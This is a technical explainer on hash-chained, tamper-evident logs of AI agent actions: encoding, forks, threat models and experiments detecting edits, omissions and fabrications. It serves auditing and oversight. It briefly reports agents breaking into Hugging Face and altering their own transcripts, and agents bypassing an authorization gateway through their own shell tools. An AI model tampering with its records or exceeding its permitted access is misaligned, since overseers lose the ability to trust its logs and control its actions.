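# Tamper-evident logs of AI agent actions: hash chains, forks and the choice of a canonical branch

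## Agent logs, forks and the question of which history counts

An AI agent is a language model that calls software tools to search files, run commands, change a database, send email or hand part of a task to another agent. A log of agent actions records those calls in order. Some of these logs are hash chains, a design that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in the early 1990s for timestamping documents. Each record in a hash chain contains a short digest, or hash, of the record before it, so if someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

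A hash chain makes alteration detectable, but it does not guarantee that only one log exists. Whoever writes the log can fork it by writing two different continuations of the same early records, and each will pass every check a reader can run on it alone. People who depend on the log must first discover the fork and then, if they need a single history, agree on which continuation to use as the canonical branch.

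### What a log contains and who relies on it

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed, with its arguments;
- the verdicts of any automatic guardrails;
- the human approval, if a person gave one;
- the command that actually ran;
- what the command changed or returned;
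- the documents and earlier outputs that the agent drew on;
- the versions of the code involved;
- the agent that delegated the work, where one did, and the authority it passed on.

The prototype leaves out the model's raw reasoning, which varies between providers and raises privacy concerns. Some providers may also forbid their customers to log it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft, or working proposal for an internet standard, requires less than the prototype. Its mandatory fields cover the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a trust level, and signatures are optional.

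Small differences in what log records contain can settle a dispute. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives two sample records for an agent that emails documents for a firm. Both contain the agent's name and version, the user, the recipient, a hash of the attachment and the time. The first also includes a permission from a separate authorization server, while the second has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface. The firm's policy requires a permission from the server, and the server has none for the second email, so that email broke the policy even though the agent's log contains what looks like an approval.

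The agent chooses the actions, but it usually does not write the log. That is the job of the recorder, the software that turns each action into a record and usually holds the signing key. In most deployments the recorder is part of the harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer in every one. None of them kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. (A language model did the reading of the source code for this audit; a second vendor's model agreed with fifteen of its sixteen verdicts.)

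An agent's log can therefore differ from what the agent did, even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection in its record. Dai and colleagues found such rejections, for this or one other reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

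The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and, usually, the recorder as well. A verifier is anyone who checks the log without having written it, such as an auditor, a customer, or a second company whose agent delegated the disputed task. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026), another Internet-Draft, names regulators, courts and insurers, and says they cannot simply accept the operator's copy because the operator can change it. The EU AI Act will also require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, but Zhao notes that this applies only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

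*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI-evaluation organisation METR on 26 August 2026, traces how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from a board the agents shared. A small part of the activity was missing from this material, and agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

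### Hashes, signatures and the head

A cryptographic hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, called a digest. The Flight Recorder and Sharif's draft both use SHA-256, which produces a digest of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. According to *Hash function*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved functions are designed to be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest fixed in advance, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. NIST's *collision* entry defines a collision as two different messages with the same digest.

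Collisions must exist, because the hash function has only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and no limit on the number of inputs. The security claim is that finding one is infeasible. Unless a weakness in the function's design allows a faster search, it takes about 2¹²⁸ hash computations, far more than any computer can perform.

An outsider who wants to replace an existing log record unnoticed must find a second input with the same hash as that record. The log's operator has an easier search, because it can draft both versions of a record before committing to either, and any two versions with the same hash will do. It could then log one version and later substitute the other, and every later record would still match the chain. The hash function must be collision-resistant to prevent this.

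Each record *r*ᵢ contains the logged event and *H*(*r*ᵢ₋₁), the hash of the previous record. Because this links every record back to the first, the hash of the latest record, called the head, depends on the whole history. A verifier who has kept only the head, from a source that the operator cannot change, can later check a full copy of the log by recomputing its hashes and comparing the last one with the head. The recorder and verifier must use the same deterministic encoding, which always converts the same record to the same bytes, because different byte representations of the same event have different hashes.

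A signer computes a digital signature on a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A recorder may sign every record, or only the head from time to time. In a signed log, a record is valid if it is in the agreed encoding, contains the correct hash of its predecessor, and is covered by a correct signature, either on the record itself or on a head that commits to it. A record at position 4 can meet all these conditions even if the same key has also signed a different record at position 4.

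### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A log is tamper-evident if a verifier can detect changes made after the recorder wrote it, and tamper-proof if nobody can make such changes. A hash chain can make a log tamper-evident but not tamper-proof, since it doesn't prevent an administrator from overwriting a file. Zhao lists "our logs are complete and tamper-proof" as one of six claims that operators commonly make, and says that no record can establish that a log is tamper-proof.

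Even the weaker property is uncommon in ordinary monitoring software. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the official documentation of eleven agent tracing tools as of 4 June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic tamper evidence for stored traces. Such tools typically store traces in a conventional database, where an administrator can change or delete an entry without leaving evidence.

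One limit of tamper evidence is that a hash chain protects a record only from the moment the recorder hashes it, so a record that was already false will still verify. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness. In 14 runs they made the harness leave the model's reply out of its record, and in another 14 they made it insert a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

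The other condition concerns who controls the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, acknowledges that one administrator controls both its hash-chained log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log from any point and recompute every later hash. The chain therefore exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without that access, but a rewrite by the administrator could be detected only by comparing the chain with a head published externally. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any append-only log inside the operator's trust domain. Such a log may be tamper-evident, but anyone verifying it still has to trust the operator.

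### Two histories that both verify

Bindschaedler and colleagues motivate their design with the example of a coding agent that deletes a production database. Investigators must then establish which command ran, which guardrail checked it and whether a person approved it. A small version of that case shows what a fork does. In it, an agent is maintaining a database, and its log has four undisputed records, r0 to r3, followed by two alternative continuations from r3.

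| Position | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | r0, r1, r2, r3 | r0, r1, r2, r3 |
| 4 | r4a: the agent asks for approval to delete a table, and a person refuses | r4b: the agent deletes the table |
| 5 | r5a: the agent stops | r5b: the agent's next action |
| 6 | (no record) | r6b: the action after that |

Records r4a and r4b both contain *H*(r3) and are signed with the same key. They form a fork, meaning two different valid records with the same predecessor. A branch is one complete history from r0 to one of the heads after the fork. Branch A ends in the head *H*(r5a) and branch B in *H*(r6b). A verifier who receives only one branch recomputes each hash from r0 onward and finds that they all match. With branch A, the verifier concludes that the agent respected the refusal, and with branch B, that it deleted a table without asking.

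No one has altered a record in this fork. The two branches match byte for byte from r0 to r3, and each later record is exactly as its signer made it. If someone had changed r2, its hash would no longer match the one inside r3, and anyone with a copy of either branch could detect the change.

A single copy of a log cannot show whether a second history exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by forking a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. Verifying the hash chain detected none of the ten forks, and grouping the records into hash trees did not help. They detected all ten when they compared the forked branch with anchors of the original, which are digests of its history that the recorder had already placed on a public blockchain.

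Zhao describes a case in which an auditor has reason for suspicion but no second branch to compare. The firm's agent log is signed and chained, and it passes verification. It records three external emails with attachments for the month, but the mail gateway's own log records four from the agent's account. The recorder may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the email outside the logged path, or a person may have used the account. Unless someone outside the firm has kept a copy of the chain's head, the auditor also cannot rule out that the firm rewrote the whole chain.

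If the verifiers find both branches, they know that the log forked, but they may still disagree about which history to treat as canonical. Checking the hashes cannot settle this, because both branches pass. They need a fork-choice rule, a procedure that takes the valid branches and returns one. A rule that prefers the longer branch returns B, which has one more record. A rule that prefers whichever branch a verifier received first may return A for the regulator and B for the insurer, so they would still disagree.

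Choosing a branch also does not establish what happened. The database server's own log or a backup is better evidence of whether the table is gone than either branch. Every verifier could agree on A, and A could still be the false history.

### Who might tamper with the log

How much a verifier can conclude from a valid branch depends on who might have wanted to deceive the verifier and what they control.

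The weakest of three adversaries is an outsider who can write to the storage but lacks the signing key. In an unsigned chain, this outsider can replace r4a and recompute the later hashes, leaving the log internally consistent. Signatures prevent this, as do hashes computed with a secret key, which *BioFirewall* offers as an option. The outsider can still destroy records or cut some off the end, but cannot create a valid r4b without help.

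A thief who has the signing key can fork the log by signing an r4b that names r3 as its predecessor and continuing from there, perhaps while the genuine recorder is still extending branch A. Seyedkazemi Ardebili lists the honesty of the key's custodian among the assumptions that all verification depends on, since anyone with the key can sign a false record that no later check will expose. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's host at some moment. They aim to protect what the recorder wrote before then and do not guarantee the truth of anything written afterwards. When two branches come to light, a dishonest operator can also claim that a thief wrote the one it dislikes, and the signatures cannot disprove the claim.

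The operator is the hardest adversary because it usually controls the recorder, the storage and the key. It can invent events, prepare both branches, show A to the regulator and B to the insurer, and delete whichever becomes inconvenient. Zhao's formal model assumes a weaker adversary, which may omit an action but never records one it did not take. That assumption is reasonable for a firm hiding a violation, but it does not fit branch A if the agent really deleted the table, because the operator would then have invented and signed the request, the refusal and the stop.

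## How a hash chain exposes alteration, and what it misses

### From linked timestamps to logs on untrusted machines

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a chain designed to prevent a timestamping service from issuing a false date, even if it colludes with a customer. A customer sends the service a hash of the document and keeps the document private. The service returns a signed, numbered certificate with the time, the customer's hash and linking information from the previous certificate. It later sends the customer the identity of the next requester.

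The service cannot back-date a document, because other customers already hold the certificates issued after the false date, and those do not contain the document's hash. It cannot forward-date one either, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not yet arrived. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, check that the two match, and continue along the chain. Haber and Stornetta found one remaining fraud, in which the service prepares a fake chain longer than even the most suspicious challenger would follow. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) describes a variant that makes this harder. The service combines all the requests from an interval into one hash, chains it to the previous interval's hash, and publishes the result somewhere durable, such as the *New York Times*.

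An agent's log is linked in the same way, but it has no other customers. One recorder writes every record. If the operator also holds the only copy, nobody else can contradict a rewritten chain.

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) applied the hash chain to logs on a machine that an attacker might take over and that contacts a trusted machine only occasionally. Their examples included an electronic wallet and a computer that monitors a network, and they mentioned mobile software agents as another possible use. The design was meant to keep an attacker who took control from reading earlier records, and from changing or deleting them without the trusted machine noticing at the next contact. Schneier and Kelsey noted that no method can protect records written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent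 one. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

### The formula and the verification procedure

The digest of the record at position *i* is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(encode(*event*ᵢ, *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁))

where *H* is the hash function and encode is the deterministic encoding. The event, its position and the previous digest together make up record *r*ᵢ. Record *r*₀ has no predecessor, so the designer picks a fixed starting value to take the place of the previous digest. Schneier and Kelsey used twenty zero bytes and noted that the choice has no bearing on security.

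A verifier then works through the log:

1. Set the expected position to 0 and the expected previous digest to the starting value.
2. Read the next record. If its position differs from the expected one, stop and report a position error.
3. If its stored previous digest differs from the expected one, stop and report a broken link.
4. If the log uses signatures or secret-key tags, check the one on this record.
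5. Encode the record and hash the bytes. The result becomes the new expected previous digest, and the expected position goes up by one.
6. If an outside source has supplied a head for this position, compare it with the digest just computed.
7. Repeat from step 2 until no records are left, then compare the number of records with any count from an outside source.

The position numbers are a convenience, since the links already fix the order. They make errors easier to interpret and let two people refer to "record 3" and mean the same record.

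### Why the encoding must be deterministic

A program can usually write the same data as bytes in several ways. JSON, a text format many agent tools use, lets an object's fields appear in any order, with any amount of white space between them.

A verifier can report a broken link in an unaltered log if it formats records differently from the recorder. For example, the recorder might run in Python and the verifier in JavaScript. If an agent's backup took exactly ten seconds, Python's standard JSON library writes the duration as 10.0, while JavaScript writes 10. The verifier then computes a digest for that record that doesn't match the one stored in the next record, and reports the same broken link it would if someone had edited the record.

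*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (RFC 8785; Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) specifies a single byte form for each JSON value. It adopts JavaScript's rules for writing numbers and text, sorts the field names, and restricts the data to I-JSON, a stricter subset of JSON. The RFC Editor published it as an independent contribution, so it is not a candidate for an internet standard.

Programs that are meant to follow RFC 8785 can still produce different output for the same record. Nora Foundation's *Canonicalization (RFC 8785 JCS)* lists four recurring kinds of bug: the order of field names, the point at which JavaScript switches to exponents for large and small numbers, incomplete two-part characters, and values such as negative zero. RFC 8785 sorts field names by their UTF-16 encoding. A program that sorts them by UTF-8 gets the same order for almost all names, so a developer could test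 thousands of ordinary records without seeing the bug. The order can differ if, for example, one name begins with an emoji and another with a full-width letter of the kind found in Japanese text.

Simpler rules may be enough for simple data. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that checks whether an agent's user has authority for each tool call. Before signing a user's message, the software only sorts the field names and removes white space. The signed data has five fields, including a user identifier, a hash and a timestamp. The arguments of a tool call can contain any number or text, so a log of tool calls needs stricter rules.

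The Agent Flight Recorder instead uses deterministic CBOR, which Bindschaedler and colleagues chose to avoid JSON's ambiguities. CBOR is a binary format for the same kinds of data as JSON, and its rules for deterministic encoding fix the order of fields and the form of numbers.

The encoding must also keep neighbouring fields apart. If a recorder joined the position directly to the event, position 1 with "20 files deleted" would give the same bytes as position 12 with "0 files deleted", and so the same digest.

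A recorder can store the exact bytes it hashed so that the verifier doesn't have to re-encode the record. Two programs may still read those bytes differently. If a record contains the field "approved" twice, once as false and once as true, some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. I-JSON forbids repeated fields for this reason.

### Editing, inserting, deleting and reordering records

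The table below shows the first five records of branch B from the database example, with r4b written as r4. The four-character digests are invented. A real SHA-256 digest has 64 hexadecimal characters.

| Record | Event | Stored previous digest | Digest the verifier computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r0 | the session starts | 0000 | a91c |
| r1 | the agent lists the tables | a91c | 3f07 |
| r2 | the agent's backup command fails | 3f07 | c5e2 |
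| r3 | the agent counts the rows in one table | c5e2 | 7b4d |
| r4 | the agent deletes that table | 7b4d | e816 |

The head is e816. Suppose someone with access to the storage tries to hide the failed backup by changing r2 to record a success. The edited record has a new digest, 1d90. The verifier accepts r0, r1 and the edited r2, because r2's position and stored previous digest are still correct. The error appears at r3, which stores c5e2 as the previous digest, while the verifier now computes 1d90. A broken link at r3 therefore means that someone changed either r2 or the digest stored in r3, and the check alone cannot show which.

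The next table lists the first check to fail for each kind of tampering. The inserted record, with digest 62ab, is a false human approval placed just before the deletion.

| Tampering | First check to fail | First check to fail if the forger also corrects the position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Edit r2 | link at r3: stores c5e2, expected 1d90 | the same, as the positions were already correct |
| Insert a record between r3 and r4 | position at r4: stores 4, expected 5 | link at r4: stores 7b4d, expected 62ab |
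| Delete r2 | position at r3: stores 3, expected 2 | link at r3: stores c5e2, expected 3f07 |
| Swap r2 and r3 | position at r3: stores 3, expected 2 | link at r3: stores c5e2, expected 3f07 |

The forger can repair a broken link by writing the expected digest into the record that failed. After the edit to r2, for example, the forger can put 1d90 into r3. This changes r3's digest, so the break moves to r4. Each repair moves the break one record further, until the forger repairs the last record and no break remains, because no later record contains its digest.

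### What still verifies

If the forger recomputes the rest of the chain, r3 stores 1d90 and has the new digest 88c3, and r4 stores 88c3 and has the new digest 05be. The log again passes every check that uses only the log, and it now records a successful backup. The forger needed no secret, because anyone can run the hash function. The head, however, has changed from e816 to 05be.

Changing only the last record takes a forger even less work, because no later record stores its digest. If r4 becomes "the agent asks for approval to delete that table", its digest changes to 40fd, but the forger doesn't have to update any other record.

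Removing records from the end of the log is just as easy. Without r4, the log has four records and shows no deletion, and all its links are correct. *BioFirewall* states that every prefix of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so a verifier who has only the log cannot distinguish a truncated log from one that was always that short. This matters because the actions that prompt an investigation are often near the end of the log.

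A chain can also verify after the contents of its records are gone. The Flight Recorder hashes a short record containing a digest of the event's details, and stores the details separately. If the details are lost, the chain proves only that a record existed. Sometimes an operator wants to delete the details. Kodathala's gateway can erase a person's encrypted data on request while keeping the record, so the operator can meet a legal duty to delete without breaking the chain.

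### What keys, signatures and an outside head add

A recorder can stop an outsider from rewriting records by adding to each one a message authentication code (MAC), a tag computed from the record and a secret key. An outsider can still cut off r4 undetected, because the remaining records keep their valid tags. MACs are also poorly suited to a log with many readers, because a verifier needs the secret key to check the tags, and anyone with the key can also forge them.

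An attacker who takes over the recorder's machine gets the key, and with an ordinary MAC could rewrite the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey prevent this by changing the key after every record. The recorder starts with a secret *A*₀, which the trusted machine also holds. It uses *A*ⱼ to compute the tag for position *j*, derives the next key by hashing, as *A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ), and destroys *A*ⱼ. (The real formula also includes a fixed label.) The trusted machine can compute any key from *A*₀, but an attacker cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys. This protection of earlier records is called forward security.

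If the thief arrives after r3, the machine holds only *A*₄. The thief can write a false r4 but cannot compute a valid tag for an edited r2. Nor can the thief replace r2 and r3, because that would require *A*₂ and *A*₃. If the thief deleted them, the log would have to stop at r1 or continue with a visible gap. There is one small exception. A thief who arrives after the recorder has written a record but before it has replaced the key can still change that record.

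To expose truncation, Schneier and Kelsey have the recorder write a closing record when the log ends and then destroy the last key. A shortened log has no closing record, and a thief cannot create one at an earlier position. The recorder also registers each new log with the trusted machine, so that a thief cannot delete the whole file and claim that it never existed. A closing record suits an agent session with a definite end. If an agent runs for months, its log has no closing record until the end, so the trusted machine needs other ways to determine how long the log should be.

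Forward security does little against the operator, which can keep a copy of *A*₀. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a mailing-list post, reproduces a message in which Kelsey warns that such logs work only if the logging machine is honest when it writes them. Kelsey also credits Jason Holt with a far more practical version that uses digital signatures.

Signatures let a regulator or an insurer check a log with a public key that cannot be used to forge records. They also tie the records to the holder of the private key, which a shared MAC key cannot do. Ordinary signatures cannot stop an operator, or a thief who has the private key, from rewriting the log. But if someone has kept a signed copy of the original, comparing it with the new version can expose the rewrite, because the same key signed both.

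A head stored elsewhere works against all three adversaries, provided they cannot change the stored copy. A verifier with the head e816 and a count of five would detect each fraud that passed above. The rewritten log ends in 05be, the log with a changed last record ends in 40fd, and the truncated log has four records and ends in 7b4d.

The head covers only the records that existed when the recorder sent it. If the verifier's last head is 7b4d, from r3, someone can still change r4 without the verifier detecting it. The Flight Recorder publishes one digest for each batch of events. With batches of 100 and one event per second, the newest records go uncovered for up to 100 seconds. An operator can also delay publication while deciding what the log should contain, and only somebody watching for the delay would notice it. Schneier and Kelsey treat the interval as adjustable. If a machine is likely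 to be compromised once a minute, it should send its records elsewhere at least that often.

Other logs can also store the head. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, two machines can exchange the current digests of their chains, and each records the other's digest in its own log. The Flight Recorder creates a similar link when one agent delegates work to another, by including the hash of the first agent's record in the second agent's record. If the agents belong to different companies, the second company then has a commitment to everything in the first company's log up to the delegation.

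### The Flight Recorder tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their synthetic log of 10,000 events, and also edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions. Eight positions were spread evenly through the log, and the other two were its last two events. The researchers tested each layer of the system separately.

| Tampering | No chain | Hash chain | Hash chain and Merkle trees |
|---|---|---|---|
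| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final event, as expected from the five-record example. It caught reordering at all ten positions because swapping two neighbouring events always breaks at least one link inside the chain.

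The 90% figure depends on which positions the researchers chose to test, so it is not a general detection rate. The chain would have exposed all but one of the edits if they had edited each of the 10,000 events in turn, but it would not have exposed the removal of the last thousand events.

The 100% result with Merkle trees depends on the verifier having unaltered digests to compare against. In a Merkle tree, the recorder hashes the digests of a batch of events in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one digest, the root, is left. The prototype does this for every 100 events and keeps the digests from the moment it seals the batch. The verifier caught the change to the final event by comparing the event with the digest sealed for it. Someone who could replace the sealed digests as well as the event would pass this check, unless a copy of the root survived elsewhere.

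The paper's threat model therefore requires at least one safeguard that the attacker cannot reach, such as an off-host copy of the log or roots anchored on a blockchain. According to the paper, detecting a cut-off end after a takeover requires off-host copies. The test log's length also helped, because its 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the final event belonged to a sealed batch. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would have no sealed digests unless the recorder also sealed its unfinished batch.

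The cost of all this is small. The researchers measured it in 30 runs of 10,000 events on one Apple computer:

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Structured records in deterministic CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| The same with a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| The same with a hash chain and Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 |

Anchoring left the median time and the storage per event almost unchanged. Compared with plain JSON logging, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper's summary says it "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. Most of the extra storage comes from the richer records, and most of the extra time comes from hashing and maintaining the chain. With Merkle trees, about one event in a hundred takes around 4 milliseconds, because sealing a batch takes longer.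 On 38 events from real runs of the coding harness SWE-agent, the full system added about 14 microseconds to the median.

At the same 48 microseconds per event, a forger could recompute the whole log of 10,000 events in about half a second.

### Events that nobody recorded

If the recorder never wrote a record of an event, the chain has no gap, because the recorder gives the next position number and link to whatever it writes next. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals, since an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace in the log.

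The gateway in Kodathala logs each of its decisions in a hash chain. In tests with two agent runtimes that still had their own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action. It never called the gateway, so there was no decision to log.

Zhao separates the integrity of a log, meaning that nobody has changed its records, from its completeness, meaning that it has a record of every relevant event. Zhao also proves that evidence of integrity alone cannot support a claim about all of an agent's actions. For example, every email in a log may have a valid permission, but the agent may also have sent one without permission that the recorder left out. The records, signatures and externally stored heads would be the same whether or not the agent sent that extra email. A verifier who has only these can therefore never soundly conclude that every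 email had permission.

Disproving the claim is easier. One authenticated email is enough, if a complete log from the permission server contains no permission for it.

Zhao cites as experimental evidence the aider test described earlier, in which the harness's own hash chain exposed none of the 28 omissions and fabrications. Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28.

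The ledger covers two things that a harness must do to run an agent. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and another part of the system logs the processes that start and the files that change. The researchers then compare the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything found only in the ledger is an omission from the record. Anything found only in the record is a fabrication or an alteration, unless it is on a short list of text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. The researchers found the faults by comparing two accounts of the same events written by separate programs, not by checking the ledger's hash chain.

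Careful reading was a poor substitute. Dai and colleagues asked two language models whether the aider records were faithful. One flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The other flagged 8 of the 14, but also 11 of 14 honest records. Both did better with the 14 invented sentences, because a reader has a false sentence to examine. One model flagged all 14 and the other flagged 11.

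Catching 28 faults that the researchers had planted themselves is an easy test for the ledger. For a harder test, they fixed all the comparison rules in advance and then ran three harnesses with a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of those records, but SWE-agent had in fact dropped them. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions listed beforehand. After the researchers extended the list of exceptions, it flagged only one.

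A harness can also give the model false results. In 14 further runs, the researchers had a program intercept software test results and change failures to passes before they reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the same false results as the harness's record. The process log still had the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, and this exposed the falsification in all 11 runs with a failure to hide.

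The ledger depends on an honest operator, because a dishonest one could rewrite both accounts. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues checked the ledger against copies that the operator could not change, the model provider's stored versions of all 708 model calls. Every call matched byte for byte. The copies include what the model received and wrote but not the processes that ran on the operator's machine, so they could not have exposed the altered test results.

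## How forks arise, and how they are classified

Two records form a fork if both are valid, their bytes differ, and both contain the same previous digest. The fork point is the last record the two branches share. A branch's depth is the number of records it has after that point. In the database example, the fork point is r3, branch A has a depth of 2, and branch B has a depth of 3.

### Forks, broken chains and shorter logs

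A verifier can find a broken chain in a single copy of a log, but needs both branches to see a fork.

Two copies can also differ in length without conflicting. If a regulator's copy ends at r3 and an insurer's copy ends at r5a, the regulator's copy is either older or truncated. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a log for autonomous agents with checkpoints that authenticate the log's digest and length at that point. Anyone who has kept a checkpoint can reject a copy shorter than the length it records. A copy that is too short shows that records are missing, but not that anyone has written different ones.

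A verifier with two copies can tell the three cases apart as follows:

1. Verify each copy alone. If one fails, its chain is broken.
2. Compare the digests at the last position of the shorter copy. If they match, the shorter copy is simply the beginning of the longer one.
3. If they differ, find the first position at which the digests differ. The record before it is the fork point.

The search in step 3 is quick, because two copies that agree at one position also agree at every earlier one. The verifier can compare the two copies at the middle position, rule out half of the log, and repeat. For a log of 5,000 records, this takes at most 13 comparisons.

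A log can contain contradictory entries without forking. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes a public registry in which recorders commit to the outputs of AI workflows. The registry accepts one commitment per recorder for each step, and identifies the step by a hash of the workflow, the step's position and its input. Nothing authenticates the workflow or the position, so a recorder can describe one step in two ways and register two outputs for it in a single, unforked chain.

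### Two processes appending to the same head

Bindschaedler and colleagues treat a fork as an attack, alongside editing, deleting and reordering. A log can also fork by accident, for example if a harness runs two tool calls at once and each process writes its own record:

1. Process 1 reads the end of the log and computes *H*(r3).
2. Process 2 reads the end of the log and also computes *H*(r3).
3. Process 1 appends r4a, which contains *H*(r3).
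4. Process 2 appends r4b, which also contains *H*(r3).

If both processes write to one file, r4b comes directly after r4a. A verifier reading the file in order finds a second record at position 4 where position 5 should be, and reports an error. The false approval inserted before r4 in the earlier tampering example produced the same error, because there too two consecutive records named r3 as their predecessor. If the log is unsigned, a verifier cannot tell an accidental fork from a forgery of this kind.

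Arcaeon, which publishes a hash-chained log for agents, measured the problem in its own software. In 41 concurrent appends, the log forked 17 times and lost three records. After the developers added a file lock, which makes each process wait its turn, the same test produced no forks and lost no records. Another logging library, waxseal, also treats reading the last record and appending the next as one operation that only one process can perform at a time. Such a lock cannot prevent forks if two machines each have their own copy of the file.

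### Restoring a backup

Suppose a log has reached record 5,000 when the agent's machine fails, and the latest backup ends at record 4,800.

1. The operator restores the backup, so the recorder finds r4800 at the end of the log.
2. The recorder writes a new record 4,801 containing *H*(r4800).
3. The agent resumes work, and the log grows from there.

The restored log is missing the 200 records from 4,801 to 5,000. If a copy of them survives, perhaps on the failed disk or with an auditor, the old record 4,801 and the new one have the same predecessor, record 4,800. The old records then form a rival branch 200 records deep, and all of them are still valid. Even if no copy survives, an anchor of the head at record 4,900 would not match the restored log once it reached that position.

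These figures come from *Chain of Consciousness* (Alex, Charlie and colleagues, 2026), a self-published white paper that specifies a hash-chained log for proving how long an agent has existed. The paper's listed authors share their names with AI agents in the fleet it describes. It is a useful example of how a specification can handle forks, but it is not evidence of how often they happen.

Under the white paper's instructions, the restored agent writes a recovery record with the backup's last position and an estimate of what was lost. Alex and colleagues describe the 200 records as permanently lost and expect a visible jump in the numbering. But their validity rules require the record at position *i* to have the number *i*, so the recovery record must be number 4,801, the same as the first lost record. If the original file can be recovered, they recommend adding the recovery record to it,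 which avoids the fork because the log then continues from record 5,000.

Restoring a log does not reverse what the agent did. If the agent deleted a table at record 4,900, the table is still gone, but the restored log has no record of the deletion.

### Branching a run or copying an agent

Some developers fork logs deliberately to see what an agent would have done under different settings. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a runtime that rebuilds an agent's state from its log. A user picks an event, and the runtime copies the log through that event into a new one. It reuses the stored model and tool replies for the copied events and makes new calls only for later steps. If a user changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from 150 onward incur new costs.

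ActiveGraph also offers frames, which are side tasks that share the run's log and later merge back into it. Nakajima recommends forks for branches that may diverge permanently or need to be stored and compared separately.

The two logs share event identifiers up to the cut, which Nakajima presents as verifiable evidence of their common origin. Matching identifiers alone do not show that the contents match. A follow-up paper, *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (Nakajima, August 2026), examined a public archive of 5,540 ActiveGraph logs from synthetic experiments, including 121 forks of 41 parent runs. Nakajima compared the 16,625 events that the forks had copied with the originals, including their contents, causes and timestamps, and found no mismatches.

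The result shows that the runtime copied these histories faithfully, but the forks were all easy cases. Every fork branched just after the end of a round, and none of the copied histories contained a call to a model or an outside tool. The result therefore does not show what happens when a branch inherits a history that includes a sent email or a payment.

To explore harder cases, Nakajima assessed all 317,296 points at which someone could have cut the logs. The software could rebuild the logged state at every one. Whether a new branch could safely continue from there was a different matter:

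| Could a new branch continue from the cut? | Cuts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 160,076 | the run had not yet made an outside call |
| Only on a condition | 120,969 | the branch must reuse the stored reply and not repeat the call |
| No | 36,251 | the log contained a model request but not yet its reply |

A cut passes a stricter test only if the outside world would look as if the discarded events had never happened, and 142,894 cuts failed it. Nakajima counted every model call as irreversible, partly because it costs money, so this figure mostly reflects model calls rather than deleted tables or sent emails.

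One separate demonstration fork did inherit a recorded call and reused the stored reply instead of calling the model again, but the model was an offline stand-in. All the logs come from Nakajima's own runtime, and all the forks were deliberate, so the study doesn't show how often logs fork by accident or through fraud.

Copying a whole agent is riskier than copying its log, because the copy may include the signing key. If both copies run, each signs its own continuation of the log from the same head. Blockchain operators have long faced this problem with validators, the computers that sign blocks and votes. The network fines a validator that signs two conflicting blocks or votes. The Ethereum Foundation's *Validated perfect is the enemy of the good* (2020) warned that a cloud provider could cause such a fine by duplicating a virtual machine and leaving both copies running.

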